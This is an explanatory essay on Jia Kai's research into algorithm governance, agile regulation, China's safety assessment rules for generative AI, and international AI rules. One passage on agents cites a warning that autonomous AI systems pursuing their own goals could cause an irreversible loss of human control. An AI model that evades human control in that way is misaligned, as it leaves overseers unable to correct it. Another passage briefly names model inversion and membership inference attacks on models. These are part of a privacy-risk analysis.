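# Jia Kai on agile AI governance and global AI rules

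## Jia Kai's career and his account of how algorithms should be governed

Jia Kai (贾开) is a Chinese scholar of public policy at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He writes about how governments should regulate algorithms, artificial intelligence and digital platforms, and how countries might agree on common rules for them. Most of this work is in Chinese, and much of it has several authors.

Jia came to policy from engineering. His staff page at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *贾开*, lists a first degree in electronics from Tsinghua University (2009), a master's from the computing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2012) and a doctorate in public management from Tsinghua (2017). He spent a year of the doctorate at the University of California, Davis, as a Fulbright scholar. He taught at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu from 2017 to 2023, then moved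 to Shanghai as a tenured associate professor. Shenzhen Daily's *AI's Next Chapter* (2026), a report on a lecture he gave that June, describes him as professor and vice dean of the School of International and Public Affairs.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University's English profile, *Jia Kai* (2024), lists two books, more than forty papers and a research post at a Tsinghua centre for industrial and environmental governance. The post helps explain why two of his regular co-authors, Xue Lan and Zhao Jing, are Tsinghua scholars of public policy. He has also written with Chen Shaowei on local government and cross-border data, and with the American scholar Martin Kenney on Chinese platform companies.

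China has no single AI law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has issued separate rules for different kinds of system, and these form the background to this work. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) sets them out in order. Rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose and rank what users see, came into force in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis" (realistic synthetic images, sound and video) followed later that year. The Interim Measures on generative AI services have been in force since 15 August 2023. Since then China has added rules on labelling AI-generated content (2025) and on chatbots that imitate human companions (2026). Providers of certain systems must also enter them in a public registry, which held more than 2,500 entries by August 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues).

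### Three questions, in order

Jia's framework is older than any of these rules. In 2017 he and Jiang Yuhao published a paper in the journal *Chinese Public Administration* on what they called the three basic questions of AI governance: how the technology works, what risks and challenges result, and what public policies a government can choose in response. The order matters because a policy chosen without understanding how the technology works may address a risk that the technology does not pose, or miss one that it does.

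A later paper, *算法全球治理* (Global governance of algorithms) by Jia, Zhao and Zhou (2022), shows how important that is. It deals with algorithms that cross borders. Jia, Zhao and Zhou do not present their argument as an application of the 2017 questions, but they address those questions in the same order.

They conclude that no general definition of an algorithm is available. The usual one, a procedure that finishes a computation in a limited number of ordered steps, suits sequential algorithms but not parallel, distributed or quantum ones. So they focus on the forms in which people encounter algorithms, rather than on their inner workings: a software product somebody can sell, code somebody can run, or a digital rule that shapes how people live and work. They then consider how closely an algorithm depends on data, using a well-known hierarchy from management theory. In this hierarchy, raw data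 become information once somebody processes them for a purpose, information leads to knowledge of how to do something, and wisdom is the ability to judge whether it is worth doing. An algorithm distilled from a particular data set has a strong tie to data. One that takes data in and returns an answer to a problem has a moderate tie. One whose designers fixed its rules in advance, regardless of the surrounding data, has a weak tie.

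Each answer brings different risks. Suppose a company may not send personal data abroad and sends a model trained on those data instead. Jia and colleagues point to two known attacks that make this a privacy risk, which anyone who thinks of the model as ordinary software will miss. Model inversion recovers personal data from the model, with varying accuracy, and membership inference reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Often the attacker needs only the model's public interface. With a search engine's ranking, the problem is what people can and cannot find, and countries disagree about what that should be. With a fixed procedure that a firm keeps as a trade secret, the main worry is theft.

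A second dimension of their scheme is whether the interests at stake belong to a private person or firm, a group such as a nation, or everyone. They add it because algorithms with the same tie to data can still raise quite different problems. For example, a company's trade secret and a technology that a state regards as strategic may both be fixed code, but they need different governance.

Jia and colleagues therefore argue that the more closely an algorithm is tied to data, the more it should fall under data rules. As that tie weakens, regulators should rely more on the existing rules for technologies, products and services. Some legal scholars at the time wanted to bring machine-learning models under data-protection law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, whose Article 22 covers automated decisions about people. Others replied that intellectual property law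 or criminal law could govern the models without stretching the idea of personal data. Jia and colleagues call the dispute unsettled, but they cautiously take a side, because under their scheme data law can cover only part of the field. They add that the classification should change as the technology does, under the principle of "agile governance", which means regulating early, in limited steps that are repeatedly revised.

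The paper gives three levels and an example of each but no test for the cases in between, so it is unclear how firmly a real system can be sorted this way. Its example of a moderate tie, the search ranking, is formed from the clicking habits of a group of users, which sounds much like something distilled from data. The scheme is more useful for prompting regulators to ask about data than for deciding which regulator has jurisdiction.

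### From the machine to its surroundings

After 2017 Jia widened his research. A paper he published alone in 2019 discussed AI and "algorithmic governance", by which he means governing algorithms and the harms they cause. (The same Chinese phrase can also mean governing by means of algorithms, as Zhang and Li use it in *算法治理逻辑预设中的悖论与范式变革*.) He and his co-authors later cited the 2019 paper on the risks of discrimination, opaque "black box" decisions, polarisation and forgery. In 2021, he, Xu Yanglan and Wu Wenyi applied the idea of "machine behaviour" to the governing of algorithms. This means studying algorithms by what they do in their surroundings, much as a biologist watches an animal in its habitat. A 2022 paper covered the whole "algorithmic society", the American lawyer Jack Balkin's term for a society that makes its social and economic decisions through algorithms, robots and AI.

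These papers share the idea that an algorithm is not a neutral tool that people use well or badly. Jia and colleagues take this from the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert, who sees an algorithm as a way of producing knowledge that is bound up with the place where it operates. They also draw on Lawrence Lessig of Harvard to describe algorithms as a fourth kind of rule governing behaviour, alongside social custom, market contracts and law. If they are right, a regulator cannot learn enough from the code alone, because the same code can do different things among different people.

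It also complicates any rule that traces a harm to a single culprit. Ordinary liability traces an injury to a faulty act or part and holds somebody responsible for it. In a system that learns from its surroundings, there is often no such act or part to find. False content online, one of the cases in the 2022 paper, comes from scattered people, some of whom are lying and some of whom see the world differently, and automated accounts then multiply it. Search rankings reflect the clicks of many users, none of whom did anything wrong.

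Their most striking example is face recognition. They report error rates of 34.7% for black women and 0.8% for white men, and attribute the gap to training collections in which about four-fifths or more of the photographs showed white men. This misdescribes the study they cite, *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The four-fifths figure is the share of lighter-skinned people of both sexes, and it describes collections that researchers used for testing, not those the companies used to train their programs. The gap in error rates is real, but its cause is less certain than the 2022 paper makes it seem, which rather supports the larger point that the faulty part is hard to find.

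Other Chinese scholars describe a similar mix of causes. Gu and Guo (2025), in *算法偏误的公共治理* (Public governance of algorithmic bias), attribute bias to the combined effect of the algorithm's own logic, the limits of human reasoning and feedback from users. Xu, in *在伦理之前* (Before ethics), goes further, arguing that some ethical risks necessarily result from inherent technical defects, such as dependence on data, rather than from moral carelessness. He therefore thinks these defects should be studied as technical problems first, and Jia and Jiang chose a similar order. This approach can understate developers' responsibility, since a firm that knows its system will reproduce the skew in its data still decides whether to release it.

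Shen, a lawyer, poses the sharper challenge in *算法透明原则的迷思* (The myth of algorithmic transparency), arguing that demanding transparency in advance is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and that holding somebody to account after the event works better. On that view, a court can leave the first question unanswered, because it needs only a result and a party who must answer for it. Chinese regulators have partly adopted this approach. As Zhang describes them, the deep synthesis rules centre on the service provider, which must manage both its technology suppliers and its users. The law can therefore name a responsible party without finding out who was at fault. This seems enough to compensate victims, but it is not enough to prevent the next harm, because a provider ordered to improve still has to answer the first question to find out which part of the system to change.

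### A delivery platform, worked through

A hypothetical food-delivery platform illustrates the difference. Its dispatch algorithm assigns each order to a courier and sets a deadline. Jia (2022), in *数字平台经济的分配影响与治理改革* (The distributional effects of the platform economy and the reform of its governance), describes platforms as matching deals, managing the production process and controlling its output, and dispatch involves some of each.

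Suppose the platform sets each month's deadline at the previous month's average delivery time and fines couriers who are late. To be safe, couriers ride fast enough to beat the deadline by a tenth. A 40-minute deadline then falls to 36 minutes after one month, about 32 after two and about 29 after three, although no engineer or manager chose 29 minutes.

The possible harms are fairly clear, including crashes, lost pay and pedestrians being knocked down, but it is harder to say who is to blame. The courier ran the red light, the engineer wrote a rule that takes an average, the manager set the fine, and the customers gave better ratings to faster deliveries. Each of them contributed, and removing any single courier would change nothing.

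The policy choice depends on both answers. Fining couriers for traffic offences does not stop the loop, and publishing the code would reveal an average that looks harmless. Measures that act on the loop are more likely to work: setting a minimum deadline, removing dangerously fast trips from the data, or requiring accidents to be reported alongside delivery times. Jia's 2022 paper also proposes a mechanism for negotiating how platforms share revenue, and couriers could use something similar to bargain over fines. If the platform had instead used a fixed rule (nearest free courier, 40 minutes), an inspector could have read the rule, judged 40 minutes too short and ordered a change. Customers would see no difference between the two systems, which only the first question distinguishes.

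### General-purpose models and agents

The first step of the 2017 framework, sorting algorithms, is difficult for much of the AI that regulators now face because, unlike the dispatch algorithm, it has more than one job. A large language model is distilled from data, which gives it a strong tie in the scheme of Jia and colleagues. It also takes in a user's request and returns an answer, which is their moderate case. If its developer publishes it for anyone to download, it begins to resemble open-source software, which they count as a public good with a weak tie. Because one model can fit all three categories, the sorting has to apply to each use of a model rather than to the model itself.

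In a June 2026 lecture reported by Shenzhen Daily, Jia described a 63-year-old engineer in prefabricated construction who taught an AI system the rules of a trade he had practised for four decades. The engineer then finished alone, in five days, the kind of project that had earlier taken seven highly qualified people three months. This is an anecdote and doesn't cover the quality of the work, but it illustrates how a user settled what a system was for long after its developer had released it. An account of the technology written at release would not have included building codes.

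The second question also becomes harder to answer. Teng, Wang and Wang (2022), in *通用模型的伦理与治理* (Ethics and governance of general models), already listed many problems with such models, including unreliable and untrue answers, toxicity, privacy and environmental impact, and traced them to the algorithms, the data and the computing power. Zhang adds that the risks of generative systems may arise unpredictably across many settings. A regulator who waits for a complete list of risks before choosing a policy will wait a long time. The Interim Measures of 2023 avoided this problem by regulating mainly the services offered to users and leaving room to develop the underlying models.

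One response is to drop the list. *中國人工智能立法* (2026) (AI legislation in China), an essay on the comprehensive law that China is now preparing to draft, warns that legislation organised around a catalogue of risks may lose sight of how the technology's abilities are structured. It calls for a law that matches what a system can do, and how well it can judge, to the task at hand. Like Jia and Jiang, the essay starts from the technology, but it examines capability instead of the tie to data. Capability looks like the better measure for general-purpose models, because two models trained on much the same text can differ enormously in what they can do.

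Jia's later work suits agents, systems that carry out long tasks by choosing their own steps, better in one respect than his earlier work does. Nobody can list an agent's actions from its code, so it is natural to study agents by watching what they do among people and other software, as the machine-behaviour approach recommends. The third question is the difficult one. Bengio, Hinton, Xue Lan and colleagues warn in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that AI systems able to act and pursue goals on their own could bring an irreversible loss of human control. In the delivery case, the regulator sees the accidents, works out the loop behind them and changes a rule, and has time to try another if that one fails. Observation can guide policy only while someone can still correct the system, so a policy against irreversible failure has to be in place before the behaviour that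 would justify it appears.

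## Agile governance and the safety assessment of generative AI in China

Jia's advice to regulate early and revise often is part of a wider idea called agile governance, which he adopted from others. The name comes from software engineering, where "agile" teams build a program in short rounds and revise their plans after each one. In 2015 a council of the World Economic Forum, the organisation behind the annual Davos meeting, proposed that governments work in a similar way. Mergenthaler, Landale and Guthrie write in *From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance* that the council preferred outcomes over rules, responding to change over following a plan, participation over control, and self-organisation over centralisation.

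The World Economic Forum's white paper *Agile Governance* (2018) gave the term its standard definition, "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking", in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments. Hua, in *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China*, traces the term from there to China's 2023 proposals for global AI governance and the United Nations' 2024 Global Digital Compact. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga (2026), writing for the Forum, apply it to pilots and sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) and call for real-time monitoring.

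Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, uses "agile governance" in a narrower sense. In Kaiser Kuo's interview *Agile Governance*, which the Sinica Podcast posted in June 2026, he says regulators normally review all the evidence, try to leave no gaps, consult experts and affected parties, and follow due process. But AI models can change within weeks, so they have changed by the time the regulators finish. The first element of his approach is therefore a change of mindset, in which regulators must move fast and give up trying to be comprehensive and accurate about everything. The second is to stop treating companies as enemies, and the third is to use light-touch tools.

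A drawback of this approach is that rules written quickly will contain gaps and mistakes that somebody has to find. Companies are well placed to find them, which is one reason to treat them as partners. But a company has more reason to report mistakes that cost it money than gaps that save it money.

### Sorting risks into classes

Xue, Jia and Zhao Jing tried to make the idea usable in their 2024 paper *人工智能敏捷治理实践* (Agile governance practices in AI). They observe that nearly everyone now wants AI governance to be agile, but that there is little systematic work on the paths, mechanisms and tools for achieving this.

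They begin by arguing that regulatory agencies, as bureaucracies, are inherently poor at handling uncertainty and at overcoming tensions between institutions. An agency has a fixed remit, and its officials apply written rules and answer to superiors who are more likely to notice a broken rule than a good guess. These habits make an agency predictable when cases are similar, but they cause delay when a new product falls between two agencies or nobody knows how dangerous it is.

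Reformers have therefore often turned to classification, and Xue, Jia and Zhao do the same. Classification is appealing partly because officials who cannot devise a new policy for every product can still put each product in a class and apply the measures that go with it. Xue, Jia and Zhao develop their dimensions of risk by comparing how business and technology develop in different fields of AI, and by reviewing how those fields have been governed internationally. They match these dimensions to a "full-spectrum" policy toolbox, which ranges from voluntary guidance to prohibition. The regulator uses the characteristics of an industry to identify the class, then looks for a combination of tools in the corresponding box. Jia's 2022 scheme had a different starting point, since it sorted algorithms by their tie to data.

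A hospital group might offer its patients a chatbot that asks about their symptoms and tells them whether to go to an emergency department, see a doctor that week or stay at home. The regulator would look first at the industry. Hospitals hold licences, employ people who can check the advice, and keep records that may later show when the chatbot misdirected someone. A mistake can kill a patient, but the hospital has a fair chance of tracing it. For serious but traceable harms, the regulator might combine published guidance, an assessment before launch, a duty to report accidents and a ban on the chatbot prescribing drugs. If the reports show that most errors involve chest pain, the regulator can require the chatbot to refer those patients to a nurse and leave the other rules unchanged.

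Now suppose a games company puts the same model into a storytelling app for children. No doctor checks the conversations, and no medical record links a child's distress to one of them. The regulator would need different tools, perhaps age limits and a cap on daily use. The features and tools in both examples are illustrations, but they show how classifying by industry, unlike classifying by algorithm, lets regulators set different rules for different uses of the same general-purpose model.

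Classes also go out of date. Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), in *分布式AI治理* (Distributed AI governance), points to the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI largely by the risk of its uses. The Act was proposed in April 2021 and came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and Jiang quotes a remark from a 2025 conference that the drafters had until then thought of AI as a set of traditional applications. Classification can therefore speed up decisions about products that fit an existing class, but adding a class is the kind of decision that bureaucracies find hard.

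### From harmful results to the process behind them

Jia examined the kind of assessment used in the hospital example in a sole-authored policy brief of early 2024, *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑* (Clarifying the logic of algorithm safety assessment). The Interim Measures of 2023 already required a safety assessment of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, but China had no clear framework for carrying one out until February 2024. That month, the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, the *Basic Requirements*. Jia calls it the first attempt by a national body in China to set out in substance what such an assessment should cover and what standards it should apply.

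Jia describes safety assessment as a reversal of traditional regulation, which responds to market failures and targets harmful results without paying much attention to how they come about. Assessment focuses on the process that produces the risk, and developers and users of the technology are expected to adjust their own work in response. It puts less weight on tracing a direct chain of cause and responsibility, and more on recording, sharing and supervising information. It also brings the regulator's concerns into the firm's production process, which he sees as a break with the usual boundary between market and government.

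He gives three reasons why algorithms call for this. First, their risks depend on the context in which they are used. The hospital chatbot, for example, might be safe for patients who write in full sentences and unsafe for those who write in dialect. Second, their workings are hard to explain, and engineers may be unable to say which part of the system caused a bad answer. Third, their risks are probabilistic, so a single case reveals little about them.

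To illustrate the third reason, suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. An inspector who samples 1,000 conversations at random has about a 90% chance of finding no dangerous answers, since 0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.905. If patients hold 50,000 conversations a day, the chatbot will give about five dangerous answers daily. The designers need to reduce this rate, but a lawsuit over one dangerous answer would not establish whether the rate is one in 10,000 or one in 100.

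The same arithmetic is a reason not to rely on a single test before launch. Jia wants assessment to build a record that people can learn from, and to prompt designers and users to intervene in time. Both aims require someone to keep checking the system after patients start using it.

### Three models and one chatbot

Jia compares three models for such an assessment. The oldest is environmental impact assessment, which countries began to adopt in the 1960s and 1970s. It demands more of projects with larger effects, involves the public widely and requires a comparison with alternatives. Jia counts as examples a framework for public bodies that AI Now, a research institute at New York University, proposed in 2018 and an eight-step scheme from the European Parliament's research service in 2019.

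Under this model, the hospital group would consult patients and nurses and compare its chatbot with alternatives such as a telephone line and a printed questionnaire. It might find that the questionnaire works almost as well and fails less dangerously. Jia reports the objection that this procedure is cumbersome and that full disclosure could expose trade secrets and create larger risks. For instance, publishing every question that made the chatbot fail would help the hospital's competitors and anyone who wanted to make the chatbot fail again.

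The second model, the data protection impact assessment, comes from Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The hospital group would first check whether its data use required an assessment. If so, it would identify the risks, report them to the regulator with possible remedies, consult those affected throughout the process, and reopen the assessment when circumstances changed. It would not have to check the chatbot against a questionnaire, and it could decide whether to publish the results. According to Jia, the regulator is lenient because respecting the firm's interests, including its secrets, gives the firm a motive to look for solutions.

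He objects that, without enough publicity and supervision, the same bargain may lead the regulator to serve the firm it oversees, a failure known as regulatory capture. In the hospital's case, officials who saw only the group's own account of its errors would struggle to notice that it left out patients who gave up and went home.

The third model is the checklist, which Canada's federal government uses. Its 2019 directive on automated decision-making requires departments to complete a questionnaire before they buy or use a system for administrative decisions. Jia counts more than 80 questions about risks and measures to prevent them, on matters such as the business process, the data and the model's logic. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four risk levels. The government publishes the results and reviews the questionnaire every two years.

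The directive doesn't cover a private hospital's chatbot, but the same method would be easy to apply. The group would answer questions about whether the advice affects health, whether a mistake can be undone and whether a person reviews the output, and the score would set the chatbot's level. The method is quick and lets an outsider compare systems. Jia worries that no list can cover everything, and that fixed questions with fixed answers may weaken the learning that assessment is meant to produce. If none of the 80 questions mentions dialect, the group can answer them all honestly and still miss the problem.

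Jia argues that each country has to strike its own balance between secrecy and public participation, and between a closed list and open-ended inquiry. The hospital example suggests that the balance also depends on the system. Comparing a system with alternatives is worth the effort when a mistake can kill, but is much harder to justify for a chatbot that recommends films.

### Rules that have already changed

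The EU's AI Act was close to adoption when Jia wrote his brief, and it has since changed. He described two kinds of assessment in the Act. A conformity assessment checks a high-risk system against legal requirements before use, and a fundamental rights impact assessment considers how the system may affect people. He listed nine items in the second and singled out two features as instructive. It covered environmental effects, and it allowed exemptions for emergencies and for organisations, such as small firms, that lacked the means to carry it out. The corresponding article in the final Act lists six items, which do not include the environment, and small firms have no general exemption. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems by more than a year from their planned start in August 2026.

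Jia found that assessment had a smaller role in the United States, which mostly regulates AI sector by sector. He highlighted the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework and a Biden administration memorandum on federal agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum set different duties for systems that affect safety and systems that affect rights. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with one that has a single category, "high-impact AI", but still requires impact assessments.

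China's *Basic Requirements* cover training data, models and safety measures, and include numerical thresholds that a firm can test itself against. A developer should reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. In a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, at least 96% should pass. The developer must also ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. "Safety" has a broad meaning here, since the document's 31 risks include discrimination, invasion of privacy and content that incites the overthrow of the state.

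These pass marks are easy to apply but fairly crude. A random sample of 1,000 answers measures a 90% pass rate to within about two percentage points, which is precise enough for checking the mark. But the hospital's chatbot could fail 100 of the 1,000 questions and still pass, and its percentage would be the same whether those 100 answers were rude or lethal.

Jia likens the document to the Canadian checklist and defends it mainly because its set questions get assessment started, rather than for the accuracy of its items. Firms have the information and resources to assess their own systems, so regulators need their cooperation. But firms left entirely to themselves may learn little, particularly in cases of what he calls "shared ignorance", where no party knows what to look for. He therefore thinks the *Basic Requirements*, which were not compulsory, should serve as a starting point for gathering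 experience and for stepping in at the right moment, not as a rigid frame for regulators or firms.

This is a sensible defence of a first list, but it depends on what happens to the answers. The document allows three verdicts, "conforms", "does not conform" and "not applicable", and Jia asks how anyone should use them. He also leaves open how assessment should connect with China's algorithm registry and its classification of algorithms, how to judge the quality of a self-assessment or an outside assessment, and how benchmarks, model cases and peer review could spread what people learn. The next assessor learns almost nothing from a verdict of "conforms". The useful information is in the answers that failed and the changes that fixed them, and a firm has little reason to share either.

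In April 2025 China issued a recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. An update after fourteen months fits Jia's hope that regulators would keep supplementing and adjusting the requirements. For his argument, it matters more whether they made the update because of what they learned from the first assessments.

### Jiang Xiaojuan's distributed alternative

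Jiang Xiaojuan, an economist at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, doubts that the state can keep up with AI even if it revises its rules often. She argues that regulators understand particular situations far less well than the people and organisations in them, that officials have weaker incentives to govern AI than companies have to develop it, and that institutions take longer to build than the technology takes to change. Various bodies published more than 200 sets of AI principles between 2016 and June 2022, but she sees slow progress in putting such principles into practice.

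Jiang proposes "distributed governance", in which groups that agree on a set of rules form communities and use technical means to check that members comply. Companies would join because they need users, who can easily switch to competitors, and because they want to protect their reputations and gain access to foreign markets. Ant Group, Tsinghua University and others worked with more than 20 institutions, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, on a standard for testing AI agents. The standard turns broad ethical demands into measurable checks, such as an audit of an agent's memory, and she argues that such certification makes it cheaper to comply with rules in several countries.

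Her best example is Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao. In early 2025 its new user agreement gave Tencent a permanent, irrevocable and free licence to whatever users uploaded and whatever the chatbot produced for them. Users protested, and between 1 and 5 March Tencent revised the terms three times, apologised, and promised not to use the content to improve its models by default. The government said nothing throughout, and no agency could have written a rule in five days.

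But the users could read the terms, whereas Jia's case for assessment rests on risks that are hard to see. A patient whom the hospital chatbot wrongly sends home may never learn that the advice was bad, let alone how often the chatbot makes such mistakes. Jiang's evidence also comes largely from firms that gave way, so it is hard to judge how often public pressure fails.

She accepts much of this. Distributed governance has no power to punish, so she leaves serious malicious use to the state. Because only developers really know how their algorithms run, she wants openness to be compulsory, and public bodies or approved researchers to be able to obtain data from platforms. This is close to the recording and sharing of information that Jia expects from assessment, and her communities could not work without it.

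A disagreement over timing remains. For models with many uses, Jiang thinks severe punishment matters more than prevention, just as the law punishes knife attacks rather than banning knives. The comparison works for deliberate misuse, but the hospital chatbot harms people without anyone intending it. Assessors can look for the cause of the chatbot's errors without banning it.

### Uncertain firms and unchecked officials

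Rules that change often can leave firms unsure what to build. Jia asks for faster work on the institutions around assessment to reduce what he calls institutional uncertainty. The problem is worse when the changing rules are binding. Liu and Yang's study of Chinese policy documents from 2017 to 2024, *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径* (China's AI governance policies), found that hard law dominated and softer constraints were lacking, in contrast to Xue Lan's light-touch tools. The study also found that policy concentrated on the early stages of governance and neglected the later ones, where most of the learning Jia hopes for would have to happen.

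Zhang defends small, fast rules, arguing that each responds to a visible problem and builds on earlier ones. For example, China introduced labelling for synthetic content in 2022 and expanded it in 2025, so a firm that followed the first rule had some warning of the second. A comprehensive law does not guarantee certainty either. Jiang cites the proposed delay in Europe and also South Korea, which passed a general AI law around the start of 2025 and whose science ministry was already open to changing the timetable that July. The defenders of agility are more convincing on this point, at least where regulators announce changes early and give firms time to adapt.

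Their answer about officials is weaker. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a comparison of four systems of AI regulation, concludes that China's central directives allow rapid, large-scale action but limit public transparency and outside oversight. Kuo asked Xue Lan whether a related case, the 2021 campaign against Chinese technology companies, was a failure of the model or another kind of agility. The campaign was fast, but it is harder to describe as a partnership, and companies that remember it may hesitate to volunteer their failures to a regulator.

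Zhu (2026), in *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, identifies six main groups with a stake in Chinese AI policy and argues that trust between them will decide whether the approach stays immature or becomes a sustainable model. Trust is hard to build if only the firm and the regulator see an assessment. Outsiders then cannot tell whether officials are being too harsh or, as in Jia's worry about capture, too friendly. Publishing each system's results and failure rates while keeping the test questions private would expose few trade secrets and give outsiders something to check. Canada already publishes assessment results for its government's own systems.

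## China's approach compared with others, and rules between countries

Jia has been comparing national AI policies since at least 2018, when he, Guo Yuhui and Lei Hongzhu published a paper on their history and features. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists two more comparisons from 2021. One, written with Xue Lan, examines how countries govern the ethical problems and safety risks of AI, then turns to Chinese practice. The other, written with N. Zhang, categorizes AI risks and compares AI guidelines from around the world.

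Countries should find it easier to agree on common rules for safety than for ethics. If a hiring program favours applicants from its own province, one government may call that unfair and another may call it good policy. If a program for calculating drug doses misplaces the decimal point, every government will call it a failure. But Chinese regulation doesn't separate safety from ethics as clearly as these examples do. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the *Basic Requirements* use it in that broad sense.

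### A parent, a night watchman and a companion

Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), legal scholars at Peking University, make a wider comparison in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (Paternalistic prevention, night-watchman care and companion regulation). They examine governments' legal tools, regulators, courts and local experiments, and find three models.

The European Union sets binding rules in advance for every industry to protect people, even where the rules discourage investment. In the United States, federal agencies mostly apply older laws after something has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, uses its existing consumer protection powers to pursue deceptive uses of AI. As of 2025, the United States had no general federal AI law, and binding new rules came mainly from individual states.

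Ling and Ma place both China and Britain in the remaining model, "companion" regulation, in which the government funds and guides companies while watching them closely. They borrow the term from companionate marriage, but note that the company is not the government's equal. Both countries write laws for particular technologies, such as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 and China's rules on deep synthesis. Both also leave enforcement to existing agencies, with one taking the lead where responsibilities overlap or leave gaps. The lead agency in Britain is the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and in China it is the Cyberspace Administration.

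Surprisingly, Britain's approach to AI governance is closer to China's than to that of the United States. Ling and Ma suggest that this may be because Britain and China are both unitary states whose governments can act quickly. They find "agile governance" in both countries, which is a reason not to treat agility as unique to China.

The grouping works less well for each state's power over companies. Ling and Ma themselves say that China's rules work as a licensing system for high-risk AI before launch, and they liken its compulsory security assessments to European methods. Prevention defines their parental model. The Information Commissioner's Office is also independent of the government, unlike the Cyberspace Administration. Their comparison is more convincing on how the two states divide work between agencies.

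### Why national rules are not enough

Even a well-designed national system of regulation has trouble with algorithms that cross borders, the subject of the 2022 paper by Jia, Zhao Jing and Zhou Kedi. Suppose a company trains a diagnostic model on patients' records in one country, runs it on servers in a second and rents it to hospitals in a third. Somebody in the third country then uses the model's public interface to find out whose records were in the training data. Regulators in all three countries could do their jobs properly and still fail to stop the leak. The first country's privacy regulator has jurisdiction over the records but can't see the queries. The third country's health regulator can test the model's answers but can't inspect the records, and the second country's regulator can see only network traffic.

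Jia, Zhao and Zhou's classification would put a model so closely tied to personal data largely under data rules, but it doesn't determine which country's rules apply. Their second dimension, the interests at stake, also helps explain why cooperation may fail. If the first country regards the model as a strategic technology, it may refuse to let foreign inspectors examine it, even when the inspectors only want to protect patients.

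In the same year, Jia and Chen Shaowei published a framework for analysing global digital governance as a whole, which they said was undergoing a paradigm shift. By then Jia had also written with others about international rules for the internet and cross-border data, and alone about digital currencies. Jia and Yu Hanzhi's 2021 study of digital taxes is the most useful for understanding how countries might agree on AI, because it covers both consensus and conflict in the same negotiations.

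International tax rules had long allowed a country to tax a foreign company's profits only if the company had a physical presence there. A search engine company could therefore earn a great deal from advertising in a country where it had no office, and pay little tax there. Governments broadly agreed that this was a problem but disagreed on the solution. France introduced a 3% tax on the digital revenues of large companies in 2019, Britain followed with a 2% tax in 2020, and the United States, home to most of the companies affected, threatened France with tariffs. In October 2021, 136 countries and jurisdictions nevertheless agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15% and on a plan to divide the right to tax part of the largest companies' profits among countries.

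Under the plan, countries where a company has customers could tax a quarter of its profits above 10% of revenue. A company with revenues of €40 billion and profits of €10 billion would have €6 billion above that line, so those countries could tax €1.5 billion between them. In exchange, governments would give up their separate digital taxes.

Jia and Yu explain the talks through "experimentalist governance", in which parties that can't agree on detailed rules set broad common goals, let local bodies try different means, and revise the rules by comparing results. Much of the tax story fits this description, since the countries shared a goal, several of them tried their own taxes, and the negotiators looked for a common rule to replace them. But the national taxes were also threats, and France could put pressure on Washington without showing that its tax worked well.

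The treaty for sharing out profits later missed its deadlines, and in January 2025 the Trump administration declared that the global deal had no force in the United States. Countries can evidently reach an agreement while they are still in conflict, but a powerful country can later reject it.

Experimentalist governance would be harder to apply to AI than to tax. Tax officials can compare results in euros, but regulators have no common unit for the safety of an AI system. Like agile governance, it also deals with mistakes by revising rules, which doesn't help after an irreversible accident. It is therefore better suited to matters such as labelling and accident reports than to the most dangerous systems.

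### Safety as a global public good

In July 2024, Jia, Zhao Jing and others released a working report at Shanghai's World AI Conference that described AI safety as a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), published the following March, examines the idea at greater length. Jia and Zhao are among its 16 authors, along with researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. It includes a notice that authorship does not imply agreement with every point, so Jia may not share all the views below. The paper recommends no particular policy and ends with a research agenda.

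Economists call a good rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others out. A cross-border oil reserve is both. Ocean fish are rivalrous, but no country can easily keep others from catching them. A satellite network can serve another country without loss to the rest, but its owner can refuse access, so it is a "club good". A stable climate is neither rivalrous nor excludable, so it is a global public good.

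Such goods are hard to fund. Suppose each of five countries can spend $10 million on research into testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and each contribution makes every country safer by an amount worth $4 million. If all five pay, each gets $20 million in benefits for its $10 million. But a country that doesn't pay while the other four do still gets $16 million in benefits. Whatever the others do, paying costs a country $10 million and brings it only $4 million more in benefits, so each is better off leaving the research to the others. If all five do that, the research doesn't get done. Blomquist and colleagues expect this free-riding from companies as well as countries.

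The result changes if one country has much more at stake. Suppose most of the AI industry is in one of the five countries, which gains $12 million from its own contribution. It will pay even if nobody else does, and the others will each receive $4 million in benefits without paying. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for states with the means and motive to provide a public good without waiting for others. They warn that powerful states acting separately may also drive each other to race.

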